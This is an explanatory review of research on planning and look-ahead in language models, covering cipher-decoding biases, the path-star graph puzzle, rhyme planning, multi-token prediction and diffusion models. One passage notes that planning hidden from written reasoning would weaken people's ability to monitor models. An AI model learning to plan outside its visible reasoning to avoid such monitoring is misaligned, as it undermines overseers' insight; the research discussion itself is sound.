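McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested whether models do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some words with less likely ones, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the least likely. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

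The errors often made the text more ordinary. For one encoded message that began "Sorry, Annathon writes", GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth" instead. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so that the encoded message fits the right answer only nine times better than a wrong one. If the wrong answer is a hundred times more likely as a piece of text, the model will favour the wrong answer by 100 to 9. A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would rule out the wrong answer, however likely it was as text.

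Models also do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 was much better at the cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which people use online to hide spoilers, than at the one that shifts each letter by two, which is about 60 times rarer in internet text. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the multiplier was 7/5 and the number added was 31.

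These effects are weaker in reasoning models but still present. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. It did about equally well on common and rare tasks until the researchers made them harder.

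They suggest that the model could favor likely text both when it writes its thinking and when it judges which line of thought to trust. As an example of the second, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, often doubted their own decoding of a cipher when the message consisted of nonsense words, because the result didn't look like English. QwQ-32B sometimes ran out of tokens before it settled on an answer.

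All of this depends on the model having learned from human text and being unsure of the answer, not on the direction in which it reads. Bayes' rule applies equally to a model that learns to fill gaps or to predict text backwards, since either would learn that sensible sentences are more common than scrambled ones. Running the same ciphers on a masked diffusion model and a next-token model trained on the same data would test this.

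## Why do models trained on the next token fail at a simple look-ahead puzzle?

A model that writes the answer to an addition problem from left to right has to begin with the digit it would work out last. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which this is almost the only difficulty. The puzzle uses what they call a path-star graph, in which several paths of equal length lead away from one start node, and the model has to write out the path to a named end node. Models that write the path in order do no better than guessing, and Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this failure to next-token training. Later experiments on the same puzzle have tested how much of the failure this training explains.

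### One hard choice and many easy copies

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. The prompt lists the edges in random order, each with the node closer to the start first, and then gives the start and the goal. Here is a small example:

- Edges: 2–6, 6–7, 5–1, 4–3, 4–2, 3–5
- Start: 4
- Goal: 7

Two paths leave node 4: 4, 2, 6, 7 and 4, 3, 5, 1. The first is the right answer because it ends at the goal, node 7. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph, so a model can't learn anything useful about node 7 in particular.

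The easiest method is to work backwards from the goal. The only edge into 7 comes from 6, and the only edge into 6 comes from 2, which is next to the start, so the first step is 2. Working forwards is harder because two edges leave node 4, and neither shows where its path ends.

A model that writes the answer in order has to do this tracing before it writes the 2. But under teacher forcing, it receives the correct earlier nodes at every step of training, which makes the rest of the path easy to predict.

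| Node to predict | Answer so far | How the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Edges 4–2 and 4–3 both fit, so it has to trace the path from the goal |
| 6 | 4, 2 | Copy it from edge 2–6 |
| 7 | 4, 2, 6 | Copy it from edge 6–7, or from the goal in the prompt |

Suppose a model has learned to copy perfectly but picks the first step of two paths at random. It gives the whole answer a probability of 1/2, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, all from the first step. With d paths the loss is ln d, however long the paths are. If each path has 20 nodes, including the start, the model can copy 18 of the 19 nodes after the start, but more practice on those 18 won't teach it to trace a path from the goal.

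Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer. In the puzzle, the cue is the part of the correct answer that comes before the token being predicted.

### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer and a Mamba network, both trained from scratch, and GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model from 2019. Each experiment used 200,000 random graphs of a single shape, with labels from 0 to 99. They trained each model until it fit the training answers, then tested it on new graphs of the same shape. An unfamiliar size or layout therefore can't explain the failures. The models gave the right answer 48% to 50% of the time with two paths, 19% to 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten.

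To test whether the models were relying on the shortcut, the researchers chose the first step for them at random. In our example, a model might receive "4, 3" as the start of its answer, even though the goal is 7. The trained models continued along the path they were given, here with "5, 1", about 96% of the time or more. The exception was graphs with 20 paths, where they struggled to fit even the training data. Compounding errors didn't explain the failure either, since the small transformer completed even 40-node paths almost perfectly when given the right first step.

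They then tried two repairs. One was to reverse the answer, which in our example becomes 7, 6, 2, 4. The model can then copy every node from the edge list, so the shortcut is now the correct method.

The other repair kept the forward order but hid the earlier answer nodes, replacing them with a meaningless placeholder in training and in use. The model then had to predict 2, 6 and 7 from the graph alone, which is a simple form of multi-token prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained this way first learns to predict the node just before the goal, which takes only one look-up, and then works backwards. On graphs with five paths, GPT-2 Large did learn the later nodes before the earlier ones.

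The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, including a control in which the model had to give only the first step. The node counts include the start node.

| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | First step only | Reversed answer | Earlier nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
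| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Reversing the answer worked on every graph shape, but someone has to know that the path is easier to write backwards. Hiding the earlier nodes doesn't require that knowledge, but it is less reliable, and it failed on the longest paths and on the graphs with the most paths. Of the two models trained from scratch, the small transformer solved only the smallest graphs this way and Mamba solved none. Most of the failing models couldn't fit even their training data, so they scored zero, which is worse than guessing.

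In the "first step only" column, the model writes a single node, so it has no earlier answer nodes to copy from. Removing the shortcut should have helped if it were actively misleading the model, but accuracy stayed at chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that the first step is hard to learn by itself, and that the shortcut does harm by keeping the model from learning what it needs from the rest of the answer. The model could have learned to trace a path by predicting nodes 6 and 7, as it apparently did when the earlier nodes were hidden, but under teacher forcing it learns only to copy.

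### Why is the first step so hard to learn?

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the difficulty as a search problem. Suppose that finding the first step takes l operations in a row, and that the network could learn any of C candidates for each one. "Find this node in the edge list and take the node before it" is the right candidate, but "take the node three places later" is also possible. There are then

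$$C^l$$

combinations. With ten candidates, three operations give 1,000 combinations and 19 operations give 10¹⁹.

The loss doesn't guide the search for the right method, because a method with one wrong operation scores no better than one with every operation wrong. In our example, a wrong first look-up might lead from 7 to 5. A correct look-up from 5 then leads to 3, which is the wrong first step. If partly correct methods never score better than guessing, a learner can only try combinations of operations blindly, and the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the path.

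Bachmann and Nagarajan list several cases in which this argument fails. Tracing a path repeats the same look-up, so a network that tends to reuse one operation has only C possibilities to try, not C to the power of l. Pretraining might already have taught a model to find paths. A transformer might join many pairs of edges at once instead of following a chain of look-ups. A model can also memorise small graphs regardless of their labels. Our example has six edges, which can appear in only 720 orders, so a model could learn where in the list to find the answer for each order.

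The last exception makes the experimental failure more surprising. The smallest graphs tested have eight edges, so there are 40,320 possible orders, and 200,000 random examples would include nearly all of them. The models didn't find this solution either, so training can miss an easier solution even when one exists. The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal proof for their arguments and didn't test very large models.

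### Shuffled edges and the causal mask

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment with two million training graphs and 11 training runs for each setting. A small causal transformer failed in every run, whether it had to write the whole path or only the first step.

One change kept each path's edges together and in order, and put the question before the graph. The transformer then succeeded in all 11 runs, with two to five paths. But as Frydenlund later pointed out, this made the puzzle too easy. The first step always came a fixed number of positions before the goal, so a model could find it by counting.

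The causal mask may make shuffled edges especially hard to handle. In our example, edge 2–6 comes before 6–7, so at 6–7 the model can connect the two by attending to the earlier edge that leads to 6. On the other path, 5–1 comes before 3–5. At 5–1, the model can't yet attend to the edge that leads to 5, so it has to connect the two at 3–5, by attending to the earlier edge that leaves 5. The model needs both rules because the edges can come in either order. Frydenlund proved that a causal transformer can represent a complete solution, but it is more complicated than a solution without the mask.

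*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) tested this explanation by keeping each path's edges in order but mixing the paths together. Counting no longer worked, but the model needed only one of the two rules. A small causal transformer could then learn the puzzle, so the mask accounts for some of the difficulty.

Models that read the prompt without a causal mask also did better in the earlier study, even with fully shuffled edges. One type still wrote its answer by ordinary next-token prediction with teacher forcing. It succeeded in up to five of 11 runs on three-path graphs when the training data repeated each graph with different goals. A model with no causal mask anywhere succeeded in at least ten of 11 runs for every number of paths, but it was also trained differently, to fill in hidden answer nodes. Frydenlund concludes that teacher forcing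 causes the failure only in combination with a causal model.

### Learning from easier cases

That conclusion was still too broad, because the 2025 study found several ways to teach the puzzle to a causal transformer with teacher forcing. The model did not learn the original puzzle, even with only nine nodes. The study used up to 100 million freshly generated graphs per run, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure.

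The simplest successful change was to choose the goal at random from anywhere on the path. In our example, the goal might be 2 or 6 instead of 7. If the goal is 2, it is already the first step. If it is 6, the model needs one look-up to find the first step, and if it is 7, it needs two. A model can learn these cases one after another. Mixing paths of different lengths also worked, as did hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer nodes during training. Models trained on branching trees also learned to solve path-star graphs, although models trained on path-star graphs themselves did not.

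After the goal is changed, the model can still use the shortcut of copying every node after the first. Frydenlund therefore argues that the puzzle is unlearnable because the original training set contains no easier versions from which a model could build up the full method, not because of the shortcut.

Frydenlund also argues that the difficulty isn't about planning. In one experiment, the model had to start by listing every path's first node with its end node, which in our example means pairing 2 with 7 and 3 with 1. This requires no choice between paths, because the model only has to follow each one to its end. The model still learned the task in only four of 80 runs. Typically it could write the first node but not the matching end node.

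This is good evidence that models struggle to follow a chain of edges internally, even when they have nothing to decide. Whether that counts as a failure of planning depends partly on how planning is defined, because following the chain is the look-ahead that the puzzle requires. But the lack of choices makes the puzzle less comparable to planning a story, where a writer has to choose between many possible endings.

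These methods all worked only on small graphs and became less reliable as the paths grew longer or more numerous. They also depended on details of the set-up. Other researchers had tried varying the goal and failed, and when Frydenlund returned to settings close to the original ones, only three of 20 runs succeeded. These results disprove the claim that next-token prediction can't learn the puzzle, but they don't show that it can do so easily.

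### How far ahead can a model learn to look?

A model may be able to carry out a method that it can't discover through training. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tried to measure these two abilities separately. They trained models to give only the first step, which removes the shortcut, and used a single path length for each model, which removes the easier cases. They call the number of edges from the start to the goal the depth, which is 3 in our example and 4 in the smallest graphs of the original experiment.

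For each depth, the researchers tested graphs with two, three, four, five and ten paths. The table shows how many of these five types each model solved almost perfectly after training on that type. The researchers trained the small transformer, which has eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, from scratch. They fine-tuned the others, which are pretrained language models.

| Model | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
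|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | not tested |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The small transformer's success at depth 3 is consistent with the complete failure reported earlier, although Xu and colleagues present the two as contrary. The earlier experiments began at depth 4, where this model failed too. Adding attention heads, enlarging its internal state or using up to 32 layers didn't help. The success at depth 3 probably isn't memorisation. A model could memorise the 720 edge orders of the two-path graphs, but the five-path graphs have 15 edges and more than a trillion orders.

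During training, the models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought them to chance level. They then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. We would expect this if partly correct methods earn no reward, which is an assumption of the search argument.

The limits in the table may not be exact. At depth 5, Qwen 3 32B solved graphs with four or five paths but failed on those with two or three, which should be easier, and GPT-4o failed only on those with four, so luck during training seems to matter. The fine-tuning sets were also small, with 2,000 graphs for the 32-billion-parameter models and 100 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, but they didn't rule it out for GPT-4o.

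They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they gave it three solved examples in the prompt and switched off its thinking. It reached depth 7, but by a more lenient standard, which counted a depth as reached if the model did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of paths. At depth 6, it was right on 83% of two-path graphs and 42% of ten-path graphs. At depth 8, it did no better than chance.

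### Doing more than they can discover

Fine-tuning on graphs of depth 6 never raised any of these models above chance, but the best models trained on shallower graphs did better than chance on graphs as deep as 8. When they failed on deeper graphs, they often chose a node on the correct path but stopped tracing too soon, which in our example would mean answering 6 instead of 2. For Qwen 2.5 7B, such answers made up 95% of the errors.

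Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the path from the goal back to the first step. For our graph, the model would write "7, 6, 2". The Qwen models learned this in only about 20 training updates and were almost perfect at depth 20, the greatest tested. This is nearly the same as reversing the answer, except that the model uses the reversed path as reasoning to reach the first step.

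The researchers then removed the small transformer's written steps one at a time during training, until it had to give the first step immediately. It could then solve two-path graphs up to depth 6, twice the depth it had reached without this training. The same network and next-token loss can therefore produce deeper look-ahead if the training data first include the intermediate steps. With three or more paths, however, the model still couldn't solve graphs deeper than 3.

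Xu and colleagues see a practical benefit in the gap, because if models can't discover long plans without writing them down, people can monitor those plans by reading the models' thinking. But the small transformer's improvement shows that training can teach a model to do some of this planning without writing it down.

### Mixing easy and hard graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) reached much greater depths without written steps by varying the difficulty of the training graphs. They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes, and asked only for the next node on the way to the goal. One training set had equal numbers of problems at each look-ahead distance up to 20 steps, and the model trained on it was almost perfect on all the kinds of graph they tested. Xu and colleagues count this as successful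 look-ahead over at least 15 steps.

The training mixture had to include enough hard cases. In graphs with randomly placed edges, most problems needed only one or two steps of look-ahead, and a model trained on these did poorly on problems that needed five. Another model, trained on problems that needed up to 12 steps, could solve those that needed 13 or 14 but none that needed more.

Saparov and colleagues examined which attention operations affected the answers and found that the models searched from every node at once. Each node's internal state records which other nodes it can reach, and each layer can merge two of these records. In our example, one layer can record that 2 leads to 6 and that 6 leads to 7. The next layer can combine these to record that 2 leads to 7, the goal. Each merge can double the distance covered, so the number of layers needed grows much more slowly than the path's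 length.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that this kind of merging allows a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, to look ahead by

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. By this formula, six layers are enough for nine steps and eight layers for 33. The network also has to be wide enough to keep track of every node, so the result doesn't apply directly to the eight-layer model that stopped at depth 3. But it does show that a transformer doesn't need a separate layer for each step.

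The main experiments by Saparov and colleagues used no causal mask, so the mixed training isn't the only difference from *The Depth Ceiling*. For a model of fixed size, the share of runs that learned the training set fell towards zero as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't learn more reliably. Models with a causal mask also had trouble with larger graphs. The researchers conclude that future transformers won't solve this kind of search with standard training, which is a lot to infer from such small models.

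Writing out the steps didn't remove the difficulty for these models. Saparov and colleagues had them write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then goes back to try another. The models could learn this with only three layers, but they still struggled as graphs grew. The Qwen models were pretrained and had an easier task, because tracing a path-star graph from its goal never leads to a dead end. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out a depth-first search and apply it to new graphs if the training examples are suitably chosen.

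### What is left of the original claim?

The best evidence against teacher forcing still comes from GPT-2 Large. On graphs with ten paths, hiding the earlier answer nodes raised its accuracy from 10% to 98%, while the network, causal mask, graphs and target answers stayed the same. Teacher forcing can therefore prevent a model from learning a task that it could otherwise learn from the same examples.

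But the shortcut alone doesn't explain the failure. Models still fail when they have to give only the first step, which leaves nothing to copy, and they can succeed with the shortcut available if the training goals vary. The failure also requires training data in which every example needs the same long look-ahead and none shows the steps before the answer. If the data include easier cases or written steps, models trained on next-token prediction can learn at least the smaller versions of the puzzle.

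Bachmann and Nagarajan anticipated some of these exceptions. They accept that special methods might make this puzzle learnable, but maintain that next-token prediction may still be less efficient than predicting several tokens at once, and that other tasks may have no such methods. Frydenlund replies that more complex tasks should be less affected, because they usually contain simpler parts from which a model can learn. That seems likely for much of ordinary text, but the random graphs suggest that a model can fail to learn to look far ahead if its training mixture has too few hard cases.

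### Planning in ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure affects stories. In their example, a hero's friend turns against him and later proves to be a double agent. The story's writer must have planned this before writing the betrayal, but a model that has already read the betrayal and the confession can predict the resolution without planning. Such a model might learn to write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation onto them. The researchers didn't test this and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

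Rhyming verse is easier to study, because the last word of a line has to meet a condition that is known in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ends with "a starving rabbit". The model represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before it began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", so the planned word affected how it wrote the rest of the line.

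In a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers explains why next-token prediction can reward planning. Suppose the question is "What do we call a person who studies the stars?" and the answer is "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", a model has to take into account that the following word begins with a vowel. Looking one word ahead therefore lowers the loss on the current word.

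The same reasoning could apply to the couplet. A model that predicts the line will end in "rabbit" can better predict that the line will mention hunger, and even a rough prediction of the ending should help a little. In the path-star puzzle, however, the model gains nothing until it can trace the path all the way to the first step. This may be why models learn to plan a rhyme but not to find a path, although nobody has tested this directly.

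Other next-token models differ in how much they plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the upcoming rhyme from a model's internal state. The classifiers worked better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, and in Google's Gemma 3 models this advantage grew from 0.11 with one billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. But the rhyme could be readable at the line break without affecting what the model writes, so experiments that change the internal state are more informative. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing the state at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, although both are next-token models of similar size.

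A good rhyme alone doesn't show that a model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger Qwen 3 models planned more successfully than smaller ones on other tasks, but that the models used little planning when they completed couplets. The models with eight billion parameters still matched at least the vowel sounds in over 70% of cases.

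## Does training on more than the next token cure the look-ahead failure?

GPT-2 Large learned to find paths when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier answer nodes, which forced it to predict the whole path from the graph alone. That works for a puzzle with a short answer, but a model can't learn to write by predicting an entire novel from its first sentence. Researchers have therefore looked for milder ways to make a model learn about text beyond the next token. Developers use one of these, multi-token prediction, to train some of the largest models.

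### Several heads on one network

An output head is the last part of the network, which turns its internal state into probabilities. Multi-token prediction adds more of them. From the same text so far, one head predicts the next token, another the token after that, and so on up to k tokens ahead. The loss averages over the heads:

$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \log p_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

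Here p_m is the probability from head m. With k = 1, this is next-token prediction. A model trained this way can still write one token at a time using only the first head. The other heads then affect the output only through how their training changed the layers they share with the first.

In the earlier example, the right path is 4, 2, 6, 7. Given the graph and the start node 4, the first head has to predict 2 and the second has to predict 6. The second head hasn't received 2, so it can't copy 6 from the edge 2–6, but it can find 6 with one look-up from the goal, 7.

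*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with multi-token prediction. Part of the method's appeal is better look-ahead, and part is that the model runs faster, because the extra heads can draft several tokens for the first head to check in one pass.

### How far one extra token goes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained small transformers on graphs with two paths of five nodes. Models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance, however much data they were given. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples, even though they still wrote their answers one token at a time.

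Longer paths are harder. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on two-path graphs with six and eight nodes per path, using 200,000 training examples.

| Training | Paths of 6 nodes | Paths of 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 45% | 45% |
| 1 extra token | 66% | 48% |
| 2 extra tokens | 89% | 46% |
| 3 extra tokens | 98% | 47% |
| 4 extra tokens | 97% | 48% |
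| Unordered set of future nodes | 100% | 100% |

Success seems to depend on how close the extra heads come to the goal. From the start of a six-node path, three extra heads reach the node just before the goal, and finding that node takes one look-up. On an eight-node path, four extra heads stop two nodes before the goal, so even their easiest prediction from the start takes two look-ups. This can't be the whole explanation, because two extra heads on the six-node path also stop two nodes before the goal, and that model still reached 89%.

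The last row of the table is for a different objective, in which a single extra head predicts which nodes appear in the rest of the path, in any order. At the start node, the targets range from the goal, which the model can copy from the prompt, to nodes several look-ups away. Mahajan and colleagues describe this as a mixture of short and long reasoning problems. The result supports Frydenlund's earlier argument that the original puzzle is unlearnable because it lacks such a mixture.

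Huang and colleagues also tried two less artificial problems. In 3-SAT, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Accuracy was 10.4% with next-token training, 28.2% when the model predicted two tokens at once, and 87.5% with seven. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). Accuracy on Countdown rose only from 60.3% to 64.9% with seven tokens, and predicting two made almost no difference. Both problems seem to require planning before the first token, so we can't predict how much the extra heads will help from the need for look-ahead alone.

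### What the extra head teaches

Multi-token prediction may help by weakening the shortcut of copying from the earlier answer nodes. To test this, Huang and colleagues used a binary tree, where each node before the goal has two possible continuations, so copying is no longer enough. Next-token training began to work on this task and improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so weakening the shortcut can't be its only benefit.

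But the tree also adds easier cases, so next-token training may not have improved because the shortcut was gone. At the last branch, the model only has to recognise the goal among two options, and at the branch before that it needs one look-up. Frydenlund's models also learned from branching trees, and he attributes this to the easier cases.

For a simplified two-layer transformer, Huang and colleagues prove how an extra head can help. In one of their examples, the prompt lists the edges 3–7, 6–0, 7–2 and 3–6, followed by the goal 0 and the start 3. The path is 3, 6, 0, so the network has to output 6 after reading the final 3. It can do this in two steps:

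- In the first layer, positions copy the token just before them. The final 3 picks up the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge list picks up 6.
- In the second layer, the final position finds the 0 in the edge list and reads the 6 stored there.

The first step is the hard one to learn. With next-token training alone, the error signal reaches the first layer only through the second, which is still untrained and averages over all positions. The token just before the final 3 is always the goal, so it is never the right answer, 6. Training therefore pushes the first layer away from the position it needs to attend to. The extra head reads directly from the first layer and has the goal as its target, so its error signal trains that layer to look one position back. The second layer can then learn to match the goal to its edge.

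The proof makes this easier than it would be in practice. It connects the extra head directly to the first layer, a choice based on what trained networks did, and trains the two layers one after the other. The path also has only three nodes, so the second token is the goal, and the extra head just has to copy it from the prompt. On longer paths, the head would have to trace part of the route. However, Huang and colleagues report similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five paths of five nodes.

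### Putting the future into the text

The training text can also carry information about the future, with no change to the network itself. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copied a later part of a text to an earlier point and enclosed it in two special markers. In our example, the training answer might become "4 [6] 2 6 7", where the brackets stand for the markers. The loss is still next-token prediction, except that it skips the opening marker. Half of the training examples stay as they were.

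The model has to predict the 6 inside the brackets without the 2 as input, which is the same task that multi-token prediction gives to the second head.

After this training, a Llama model with one billion parameters perfectly solved graphs with two, five and 20 paths of five nodes, without writing any notes in brackets. Ordinary next-token training had left it at chance on all three. With the new training, it still scored at chance on graphs with two paths of ten nodes unless it wrote a note first, which raised accuracy to 91%. A three-billion-parameter model solved these graphs without notes. With ordinary training, the larger model had solved the graphs with two or five paths of five nodes, but not those with 20.

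The notes also helped a model carry out a graph algorithm step by step. On the largest problems, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% without notes and 51% with them. Results were mixed when Thankaraj and colleagues had GPT-4 compare short children's stories from models trained with and without inserted sentences. When the researchers specified a future sentence for the story to reach, GPT-4 chose the story from the model trained with insertions 77% of the time. When both models simply continued a story, it chose that model's version only 40% of the time, apparently because of how the stories ended. The researchers leave pretraining with inserted text to future work.

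### From puzzles to pretraining

Mahajan and colleagues pretrained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using the same data for each objective. As well as the unordered set of future tokens, they tested a learned summary of the future text as a prediction target. They trained a second language model to read text from right to left, then trained the main model to predict the second model's internal state from the text so far. This state is meant to keep what matters about the rest of the text and drop details that nobody could predict. In the table, a maths or programming problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is right.

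| Benchmark | Next token only | 1 extra token | Unordered set, next 100 tokens | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 33.1% | 35.1% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 50.0% | 54.1% |
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 66.2% | 76.6% |
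| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 53.1% | 55.2% | 45.9% | 55.9% |

Training models to predict one extra token improved their programming but made their maths worse. A model trained to predict an unordered set of tokens solved the path puzzle perfectly, but it did no better on maths than a model trained only on the next token, and clearly worse on the science questions. Success on the puzzle is therefore a poor guide to which objective will produce a better language model.

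The learned summary has the best overall results. However, it beats next-token training on the harder maths problems by less than a point, within the margin of error, and is slightly behind on school maths. It also roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because the backward model is as large as the main one. Mahajan and colleagues defend this by arguing that developers are running out of data faster than computing power, but they don't compare it with a next-token model trained with the same amount of computation. The ranking also changes with model size. At three billion parameters, DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction did best on most tasks, but at eight billion it fell about ten points behind next-token training on both sets of science questions.

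Teoh identifies a problem with multi-token prediction that may explain part of the gap between puzzles and ordinary text. Suppose an extra head gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, and the ordinary head gives it 0.6 once the model has read up to that point. The extra head's error of 0.8 is the sum of the 0.4 by which it falls short of the ordinary head and the 0.4 by which the ordinary head falls short of certainty. Teoh finds that the second part is much noisier and interferes with learning, increasingly so in larger models. In models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, removing that part from the training signal improved both next-token prediction and benchmark accuracy over standard multi-token prediction.

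Some of that noise is unavoidable in prose, where even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. In the path puzzle, the graph determines every node of the answer, so a head that predicts further ahead has a definite target to learn. This makes the puzzle an unusually favourable case for training on more than the next token.

### Starting from the goal

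Masked diffusion models can avoid the difficult first step by filling in the answer in a different order. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of transformer as a diffusion model and as a left-to-right model with a causal mask, using up to 50 million new graphs per run. As the graphs grew, the left-to-right model needed far more examples than the diffusion model. The researchers recorded the diffusion model filling in the path backwards from the goal, one look-up at a time.

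Two changes to the task show that this order accounts for the advantage. When the researchers trained both models on the reversed path, the left-to-right model learned about as quickly as the diffusion model. When they asked only for the first step, the diffusion model had no later nodes to fill in first, and it needed about as many examples as the left-to-right model. The models performed similarly in both tests even though only one had a causal mask, so the mask itself seems to have mattered little here. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model avoided the need to look ahead rather than learning to do it.

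The diffusion model can also start somewhere other than the goal. In another version of the puzzle, the paths branched at both ends and the prompt gave a node in the middle. The model started at that node and worked outwards in both directions.

The left-to-right model learned many of the graphs, but only when the loss also covered the list of edges in the prompt. With a loss on the path alone, it failed to converge within the same 50 million examples. It isn't clear why predicting a shuffled list of edges helps so much. Pretraining normally applies the loss to all the text, so experiments that apply it only to the answer may make next-token prediction look worse than it is.

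Diffusion training doesn't always teach a model the backward method. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports eight training runs of a standard diffusion model on graphs with five paths of five nodes, changing only the random seed. Some runs solved the puzzle, while others stalled. In a failed run, the model filled in the start and the goal, then guessed the first step and continued forwards, as a next-token model does. Random masking trains the model on every order, but only the backward order makes this puzzle easy, so a model can settle on the wrong one. Hiding the early nodes more often sped up learning at first but lowered final accuracy.

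### Writing in blocks

Diffusion models often write long texts in blocks, finishing one before they start the next. This can interfere with the backward method, depending on the order inside each block. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ordinary block diffusion solved the puzzle. It completes the blocks from left to right but can fill the tokens inside each block in any order. A variant called Jigsaw completes the blocks in whatever order is easiest but writes from left to right inside each one. It failed completely with blocks of four tokens, partly succeeded with blocks of two and was almost perfect with blocks of one. When blocks had more than one token, Jigsaw could choose the block nearest the goal but then had to begin with the token in that block that was furthest from the goal.

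Trainin and colleagues also had their diffusion model write a ten-node path in two blocks of five. It filled the first block forwards and the second mostly backwards, so it could no longer find the first step the easy way, by working back from the end of the path.

Filling in several tokens at once makes diffusion models faster but undermines the step-by-step method. On paths of 20 nodes, the model got 99.6% of the nodes right when it filled in two per round, 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. Similarly, when multi-token models write several tokens at a time, errors build up from one block to the next. To prepare the heads for imperfect context, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, trained them on partly hidden text as well as full text. This raised average scores on maths and language tasks by up to 2.46 points over standard multi-token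 prediction.

### When free order hurts

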